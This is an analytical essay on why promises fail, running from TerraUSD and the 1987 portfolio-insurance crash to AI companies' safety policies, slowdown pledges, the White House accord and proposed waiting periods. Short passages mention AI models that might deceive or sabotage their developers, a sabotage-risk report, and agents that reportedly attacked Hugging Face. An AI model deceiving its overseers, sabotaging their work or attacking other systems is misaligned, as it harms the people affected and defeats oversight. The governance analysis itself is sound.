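The three promises described so far were backed by assets that kept some value after confidence had gone, such as bonds, foreign currency or loans to sound companies. TerraUSD had much less backing of this kind. It was a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a constant value, in this case $1. Most large stablecoins hold dollars or government debt in reserve, but TerraUSD relied mainly on LUNA, a second token from the same company, Terraform Labs. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, or do the reverse.

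In calm conditions, the ability to exchange TerraUSD for LUNA kept TerraUSD's price near $1. If it fell to 98 cents, traders could buy TerraUSD, exchange it for $1 worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep 2 cents. These trades reduced the supply of TerraUSD and pushed its price back up. But each exchange also created more LUNA, and people wanted LUNA mainly because they expected the network to succeed. This is *circular backing*, in which the value of the asset backing a promise depends on people believing the promise.

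A simplified calculation shows where the limit lies. Let *V* be the value that investors put on the entire network, *U* the amount of TerraUSD in circulation, and *N* the number of LUNA coins. Holders of TerraUSD have a claim on the first *U* dollars, so each LUNA coin is worth

(*V* − *U*) / *N*.

If *U* is $18 billion and *V* is $40 billion, all the LUNA is worth $22 billion. If *V* drops by a quarter to $30 billion, LUNA drops by 45%, to $12 billion. If *V* drops to $18 billion, LUNA is worth nothing, and no number of new coins can pay TerraUSD holders in full. A panic among holders reduces *V* directly.

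In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) used public transaction records to reconstruct TerraUSD's collapse. They found that demand for TerraUSD came largely from Anchor, a savings programme on the same network that paid about 19.5% a year when comparable programmes paid 2% or 3%. Borrowers' payments never covered that interest, so Terraform Labs and a related foundation subsidised it, partly by converting LUNA into TerraUSD. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. At times more than half of the loans went to people who deposited the borrowed money back into Anchor. By May, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in circulation.

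Doubts about TerraUSD grew gradually. LUNA peaked at $119 on 5 April and then fell with other cryptocurrencies. During April fewer people joined Anchor and more left. On 7 May two large holders withdrew between 375 million and 400 million TerraUSD. One of them moved 175 million to another trading network around noon but began selling only that night, after other large holders had started to leave. Terraform Labs was moving 150 million TerraUSD between trading pools that evening. The transfer was routine and should, if anything, have raised the price slightly, but heavy selling began within minutes. By the end of the day TerraUSD was only about half a cent below $1.

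The foundation had a reserve, mostly in bitcoin, and spent about $2.5 billion of it defending TerraUSD's price. This equaled roughly 14% of the TerraUSD in circulation, and everyone could see that it wasn't enough. Late on 9 May the total value of LUNA fell to the total value of TerraUSD. Liu and colleagues note that investors who had correctly accounted for the effect of new coins would have had no special reason to react then. But many investors had been watching for that moment, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. As people exchanged their TerraUSD, the supply of LUNA grew from under 1 billion coins to 5.89 trillion between 11 and 13 May. By the end of 13 May TerraUSD, whose network had been worth $50 billion, was trading below 20 cents.

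Every transaction was public, so in principle all holders had the same warning, but in practice the records helped people who had the time and skill to use them. The largest accounts, with more than 10 million TerraUSD each, lost an average of 26%, while the smallest, with less than 1,000, lost 76%. On average, owners of the smallest accounts kept adding money until 10 May.

TerraUSD had survived a similar scare in May 2021, when its price fell by about 10% and then recovered. Many holders took the recovery as proof that the design worked. The SEC has since alleged that the trading firm Jump Trading secretly bought more than 62 million TerraUSD and received discounted tokens in return. If so, the recovery depended partly on hidden support. In 2022 the support was public, and there was about eight times as much TerraUSD to support. The earlier recovery may also have done harm later. Older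 accounts lost more in 2022 than newer ones of similar size, and the researchers suggest that their owners may have stayed because they remembered the recovery.

Liu and colleagues find that growing worry about the system explains the collapse better than an attack by a single trader does, though they don't claim that the collapse was inevitable. The subsidies would have had to end at some point, and circular backing explains why so little was left when they did.

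### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

Portfolio insurance failed while its users were still following the strategy exactly, unlike the promises in the other four cases, which failed when people lost confidence in them.

Portfolio insurance was a rule for selling shares as prices fell, which large investors such as pension funds used to limit their losses. Despite the name, it involved no insurer. Suppose a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $90 million. In one simple version of the rule, the fund holds shares worth five times the gap between its value and that minimum, here 5 × $10 million = $50 million, and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $95 million and the gap is $5 million, so the rule allows only $25 million in shares. The fund now has $45 million in shares and must sell $20 million. It will not drop below $90 million unless prices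 fall by more than 20% before it has time to sell.

For a single fund that is a reasonable assumption, because its sales are too small to move the market. When many funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down, and the lower prices require more sales. If each 1% fall leads to selling that lowers prices by another *k*%, an initial fall of 1% becomes

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*) per cent.

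With few users, *k* might be 0.1, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.1%. With more users, *k* might be 0.5, which makes the total fall 2%, or 0.8, which makes it 5%. If *k* is 1 or more, each round of selling causes another at least as large, until the funds run out of shares or new buyers arrive. Each new user raises *k* a little, so the protection weakens as more people adopt it.

In practice the funds mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a group of shares, because futures were cheaper and quicker to trade. A US regulator, the CFTC (1988), describes a "cascade theory" of how this could bring down the shares themselves:

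1. Share prices fall, and portfolio insurers sell futures.
2. The selling pushes the price of futures below that of the shares they follow.
3. Other traders buy the cheap futures and sell the shares, to profit from the difference.
4. Share prices fall further, and the insurers sell more futures.

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth, a larger drop than the rule in the example could withstand. By the end of the month the December futures contract on the main share index was 24% below its August peak. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, studied the crash for two months and blamed much of it on selling by portfolio insurers.

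The CFTC disputed the cascade theory, calling it "a persistent assertion", and government staff who reconstructed the trading concluded that no single factor explained the size of the fall. Share prices also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so it was probably not necessary for a crash, though it could still have made the American one deeper.

Soros (1988), in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, thought that the debate paid too much attention to liquidity, the ease of buying and selling, and too little to the balance between buyers and sellers. He said that devices such as portfolio insurance upset this balance by making people sell because prices had fallen, and that an illusion of liquidity encourages such behaviour. As evidence he cited a 6.7% fall in share prices on 8 January 1988, which he said only trend-following could explain. The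 lack of another explanation is weak evidence, but his remark about illusion describes the mistake of portfolio insurance users well. Each fund had planned on finding buyers at close to the current price, but potential buyers who knew how much automatic selling was still to come had good reason to wait.

### Five ways for a promise to fail

Most of these collapses involved more than one weakness. The Reserve Primary Fund rewarded the investors who left first, and Silicon Valley Bank seemed to do the same for depositors. TerraUSD had circular backing, and its defenders also had too little money. The table gives the weakness each case shows most clearly, with an example of how it might appear in an agreement on AI.

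| Way of failing | Clearest case | In an agreement on AI |
|---|---|---|
| First to leave gains | Silicon Valley Bank | The first company to restart training gets a head start, so each one hurries once it expects the others to restart. |
| Defence too costly to sustain | Sterling | A government promises to enforce a pause, and companies that can see the economic cost wait for it to give in. |
| One breach discredits all | Reserve Primary Fund | Inspectors miss one secret data centre, and members stop believing every other inspection. |
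| Circular backing | TerraUSD | The only penalty for leaving is expulsion, which costs nothing once the other members are leaving too. |
| Protection that fails when all need it | Portfolio insurance | Each company plans to switch to a rival's model if its own proves unsafe, and then all the models turn out to have the same flaw. |

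## Safety policies that AI companies write for themselves

A frontier developer can make a safety promise on its own by publishing the conditions under which it will train and release its models. Anthropic did so first, in September 2023, with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and at least eleven other companies have since published similar policies. They most resemble Britain's promise to defend the pound, because the party that makes the promise also decides whether to keep it, and everyone can see that keeping it may become very expensive.

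The usual policy has four parts. A *capability threshold* is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making a biological weapon. A test estimates whether a model has that ability. The policy then lists the protections such a model needs, for example filters that block questions about weapons and security to prevent theft of the model. Finally, the company states what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready, which in the early RSP was to stop.

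The weak point in these policies is often the test of whether a model has passed a capability threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's release of its model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established whether the model had passed the threshold for weapons, but gave it the stronger protections anyway. Anthropic was cautious, but a company in more of a hurry could treat the same unclear result as a reason to use weaker protections.

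Even if everyone lost faith in a company's safety policy, its filters would still block questions about weapons. Its promise to stop development is more fragile, because the company keeps it partly to avoid a scandal and partly because it hopes a rival won't simply take its place if it stops.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

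Anthropic's policy always had an *escape clause*, a term that lets a party relax its promise under stated conditions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, in October 2024, set a much lower bar in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would also press the US government to regulate.

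Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the implied promise altogether. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, the company now keeps two lists: what it will do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protections already in place stayed on the first list. More demanding protections moved to the second, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model. The earlier policy set a high level of future protection, which Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless. The new policy sets a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

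The company has revised the policy four more times since then. On a page last updated on 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4, from July, as current. The policy has had nine versions in just over three years. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need the consent of anyone who relied on the old one.

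### What Anthropic promises if its rivals behave well

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains what remains of the company's promise to hold back. Its first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research.

There are two ways to meet that threshold. In the first, the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. A company progressing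 at double speed would then have to achieve a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have | What it will then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | A highly capable model, now or imminently, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
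| Rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better protection | "Strong evidence" that a competitor's measure is significantly better, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

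Anthropic describes these as commitments for cases in which it can be "confident" that other developers are following its recommendations to the industry. It does not define "confident", and it gives no probability, list of acceptable proof or outside judge for "clear evidence" and "strong evidence". The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. A rival that wanted to bind Anthropic to these commitments by following the recommendations therefore can't know in advance what evidence it would have to show.

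The commitment in the second row applies only if every company meets its condition, so one secretive developer could keep it from ever applying. As in the six-company stag hunt, such a condition can easily fail even if each company is fairly reliable.

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the most likely case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic had a clear lead and paused to make a model safer, a rival could release it from its promise by catching up. The company says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that commits it to very little.

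### Whether Anthropic was right to change it

Anthropic mainly argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argues that if admitting a model has reached a threshold means stopping work or paying for very costly protections, a company has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached it.

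Anthropic's records offer some support for the argument about honesty. Under the old policy, the company had to write a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the duty to write the safety case. In November, the company announced that it had met the higher threshold, which carried much lighter consequences.

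This is what one would expect if the consequences of an admission affect whether a company makes it. A critic could fairly say instead that the company moved a threshold because its models were about to cross it. Both descriptions may be true, and they point to a trade-off. Companies will honestly announce that they have reached a threshold if doing so requires nothing of them, but such a threshold won't restrain them.

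The argument against pausing alone works for long pauses but is weak for short ones, because a company a few months ahead can stop for several weeks and still be among the leaders. It also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself. And it ignores how other people would react. Williams and Freund think that a costly pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a company would have the same effect if it published a report calling the risk unacceptable but carried on anyway.

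Critics also complain that people had relied on the promise. People had reason to rely on it, since Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and, as Williams and Freund put it, "failed to correct that impression". Even in the introduction to version 3.4, the company describes its old policy as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did, leaving out the escape clause.

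Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause, then came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the old promise was partly a bluff, and Anthropic did better to withdraw it in a calm month than to break it with a dangerous model ready for release. Britain's government held to its own promise until the last day, then had to abandon it anyway and lost a good deal of money. This is a good defence of Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting people think for two years that the promise was firmer than it was.

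The remaining worry is that other companies will use the change to justify weakening their own policies. Amodei sees imitation as beneficial and calls it a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method, but replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race for capability and that its own safety standards are still far too low.

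### What other companies say about their rivals

The clauses provide a little evidence about whether companies imitate each other. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a clause about rivals in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. The dates don't prove that either company copied Anthropic, and Google DeepMind removed the broadest part of its clause seven months after adding it.

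By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered, explicitly or implicitly, a model's *marginal risk* relative to rivals' models, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each used the idea differently.

OpenAI could relax its protections if a rival had a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections, but only after judging that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than that rival. The last condition is useful because it prevents OpenAI from setting a new lowest standard.

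Google DeepMind at first wrote that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. After September 2025, only a narrower clause remained, under which the company might adjust the security around a model if publicly available models had about the same abilities and weaker security.

Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. On a literal reading, if two companies each had a model that could help with the same attack, neither model would meet this definition, and each company could cite the other's model as the reason. Meta would then have nothing to announce, because it would not be invoking an exception.

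Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubt that companies can make the judgements these clauses require. A company has to work out what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it, though rivals keep some protections secret. It must then show that lowering its own standards would leave the total risk about the same. That often won't be true, because some harms grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

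A company's mistaken belief that a rival has weak protections can become true, as in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose each of six companies has an independent 10% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one does is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). Once that company lowers its own protections, the other five have a rival whose protections really are weak. If their clauses each require only one such rival, all five can lower their protections at once.

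### How small increases add up

Standards can also slip without any company behaving badly. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and each company will release a model only if it raises that chance by no more than a twentieth. Nobody would call such an increase large. But each company compares its model with the world as it stands, including everything its rivals have released, so after *n* releases the yearly chance could be

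1% × 1.05*ⁿ*.

If six companies each release two models a year and use their full allowance, the chance rises from 1% to 1.34% after six months, 1.80% after a year and 3.23% after two. It more than triples even though every company keeps to its limit every time. If they had all compared the total risk with its level on a fixed date, they would have used up the whole allowance when the chance reached 1.05%.

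The figures are invented, and new protections can also reduce risk. The problem is that the baseline moves, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of "risk creep". Version 3.4 has a partial check against this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and the company must say so if the total risk from its own models is significant. Neither requirement limits how far that total can rise.

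### How well companies keep their promises

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several small failures. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company thought these failures posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by allowing six months between rounds instead of three. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it also pays for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the results were safe.

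*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments they had signed up to. The US government first announced these commitments, which cover matters such as outside testing and protection against theft, in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores measure openness more than security, because a company can guard its models well without saying so. But when outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping a promise, that promise gives its rivals little reason to keep their own.

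A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on the wording of a safety policy. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its policy. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the policy required extra protections at that level in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them and thereby breaking a new California law that holds large developers to their own published policies. OpenAI denied this. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra protections only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

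OpenAI may have been describing its intention accurately, but it wrote the rule, tested the model and then explained what the rule had meant, so outsiders had little to rely on. Anthropic does not define "confident", which leaves room for the same kind of argument.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version of the filing with two earlier ones. In the first, dated 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second, a week later, it added that this had happened before.

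The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has seen. Counting expected progress is sensible, since by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is over. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. The timing is also open to doubt. METR, an outside evaluator, judges it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

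The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Version 3.4 recommends that a company at this threshold make a strong argument that neither insiders nor even a top-tier state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Its own list consists of ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had already completed its goal for those internal attempts on 6 October, nearly three months early and by its own assessment.

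Later in November, Anthropic went further than its list required. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz adds that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones.

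A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when rivals are only a few months behind, and it weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and can choose differently next time. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No company could hold back for that long alone. To slow down further, Amodei proposes legislation and pacing, in which developers deliberately limit how fast capabilities advance. He wants governments and the industry to pace development together.

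## Agreements among AI companies to slow down together

If every AI company slows down at once, none has to fall behind. In 2026 the leaders of the biggest companies publicly argued for this, though most of their proposals depended on their rivals or on governments.

### How sure each company has to be

A company that breaks a pledge to slow down gets a head start if the others keep it, but only a dangerous race if they all break it too. The stag hunt doesn't fit this situation, because a hunter who goes for hares gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does.

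Suppose two companies pledge to slow down. If both keep the pledge, each gets 4, and if both break it, each gets 2. If only one breaks it, that company gets 3 and the loyal one gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other company keeps the pledge. Keeping it is then worth 4*p*, and breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping pays if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

Suppose six companies sign, each decides independently whether to keep the pledge, and a single breach ruins it for everyone who kept it. If each of the other five keeps the pledge with probability *q*, all five keep it with probability *q*⁵. That has to be at least 2/3, so *q* has to be at least about 92%.

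The answer depends on how much a company gains by breaking the pledge alone. If that gain rises from 3 to 5, breaking the pledge is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Keeping it is worth 4*p*, which would equal 2 + 3*p* only if *p* were 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the company fails the certainty test: it does better by breaking the pledge even if it is certain the others will keep it.

| Payoff from breaking the pledge alone | How sure a company must be of one rival | How sure it must be of each of five rivals |
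|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | 67% | 92% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |

The pledge could also be designed to work without all six companies. Suppose it needs only five, so that a company that keeps it gets 4 as long as no more than one other breaks it, and a company that breaks it gets 3 only if no other company does. Each company then needs to be only about 71% sure that each of the others will keep the pledge.

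The independence assumption is also doubtful, because AI companies read the same news and watch one another. If the other five would either all keep the pledge or all break it, the required confidence falls back to 67%. But companies that react alike will also lose faith in the pledge at the same time.

### What models of AI races add

The payoffs above are invented. Researchers who model AI races instead derive payoffs from the cost of precautions, the speed gained by skipping them and the risk of an accident. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a race of this kind between two developers, who choose in every round whether to take precautions. Precautions cost *c*, and a developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast. In each round the two share an income *b* from their products in proportion to their speed. With *b* = 4,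 *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, each developer's income per round is:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Skips them | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In the model, a developer always earns more income by skipping precautions. The reason to take them is that, although the first developer to finish wins a large prize, one that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

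We can see the effect of that risk by ignoring the income and counting only the prize. Suppose winning alone is worth 1 to a careful developer and 1.5 to a careless one, because the careless one wins sooner. Let *r* be the probability of disaster. Two careful developers get 0.5 each. A careless one racing a careful one gets 1.5(1 − *r*) on average, and its rival gets nothing. Two careless ones get 0.75(1 − *r*) each on average.

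| Risk of disaster, *r* | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both developers do better if both skip precautions. |
| 33% to 67% | Both do better if both are careful, but each gains by being careless. This is a prisoner's dilemma. |
| Above 67% | Each wants to be careful if the other is. This is a coordination game. |

Even in the coordination game, a developer needs less confidence that its rival will be careful when the risk, *r*, is higher. It must be about 82% sure at *r* = 70%, but only about 43% sure at *r* = 80%. Two companies that sign the same pledge could therefore face different games if one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does.

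In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue against punishing all risk-taking, because when the risk is small, this holds back work that would benefit everyone. They propose letting developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions only for those who enter it and then break it. In their model, this gives socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they consider for a short race, whether the other developers or an institution impose the sanctions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this research, describes the agreements as bilateral, with each party accepting in advance a penalty for misbehaviour. It also reports that when some developers have far more connections and influence than others,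 a regulator has less conflict to resolve.

A sanction can make the pledge worth keeping even in the hopeless case, where being the only company to break it is worth 5. If breaking the pledge brings a fine *F*, keeping it pays when *p* ≥ 2 − *F*. With a fine of 1, a company must be certain that the others will keep the pledge. A fine of 1.5 lowers the required probability to 50%, and with a fine of 2, keeping the pledge pays whatever the company expects of the others.

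The agreements Han and colleagues modelled are voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, so their result does not support voluntary pledges in general. In their model, developers also gradually copy whichever strategies have done best, but half a dozen companies in a single race have few examples to copy, and nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends the race. A disaster in the model harms the developer that took the risk, whereas a real one could also harm careful rivals and the public. Sanctions are also useless if nobody notices the breach, which was a recurring problem with the promises of 2026.

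### The first calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

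The signatories did not promise to do anything themselves, so they had no pledge to break. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Common knowledge that coordination is necessary doesn't reduce what a company gains by breaking a pledge.

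Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), contained a firmer commitment. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their models safer.

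His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first one alone. That step would give embedded evaluators, outside examiners with employee-like access, a continuing place inside the company. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires the participation of the other companies in democratic countries, and the third requires that of governments, including authoritarian ones. The evaluators are supposed to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and commitments, so they might well notice a breach there, but they can't see what happens at a company that hasn't let them in.

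The other leaders' endorsements that day were much vaguer. A "slower pace" has no agreed unit or starting point, and outsiders could hardly tell a company that had slowed by a tenth from one that had a bad month, so it would be very hard to accuse anyone of breaking the promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and senior executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

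1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

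Each company can carry out the accord's measures alone, and none of them limits how fast it may develop AI. This makes the accord modest but fairly robust, because a company benefits from knowing what its own models are doing even if its rivals don't check theirs. The regular meetings at which the companies will set standards do depend on others, as does the possibility that the measures will eventually become law.

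The auditor would probably be the first outsider to notice a breach, and would report it to the audited company's board committee. Rivals would find out only if somebody told them, and even then would have no formal remedy. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

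The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the accord as completing the job and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start", and Duball quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying much the same. Sacks's view amounts to an objection to any further pledge, because if each company looks after its own models, there is no need for a joint slowdown. This argument assumes that the danger comes only from carelessness, but the companies' own leaders were worried that careful work takes time and that competition doesn't leave them enough of it. Even if a better audit shows that a company needs another three months, its rivals don't have to wait.

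The accord initially had no dates. The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies, which now included SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for its board committee to have met.

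Deadlines help because anyone can tell on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor has examined any models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also notes that a company faces no penalty for missing any of the dates.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

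In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei discussed *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He proposed a law requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would begin at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic's own experiment is limited to 14 days.

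The difference between those two numbers is a rough measure of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept without its rivals. Investors seem to have expected the 14-day wait to cost the company little. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though investors might have been relieved for other reasons.

The wait wouldn't delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait, the version proposed for law, would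 therefore fall well short of the one or two years Amodei had hoped for.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) had already made a more generous calculation. He assumed that six more generations of models would pass before humans lost control, and that no research would happen during the 14-day wait for each one. The waits would then add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

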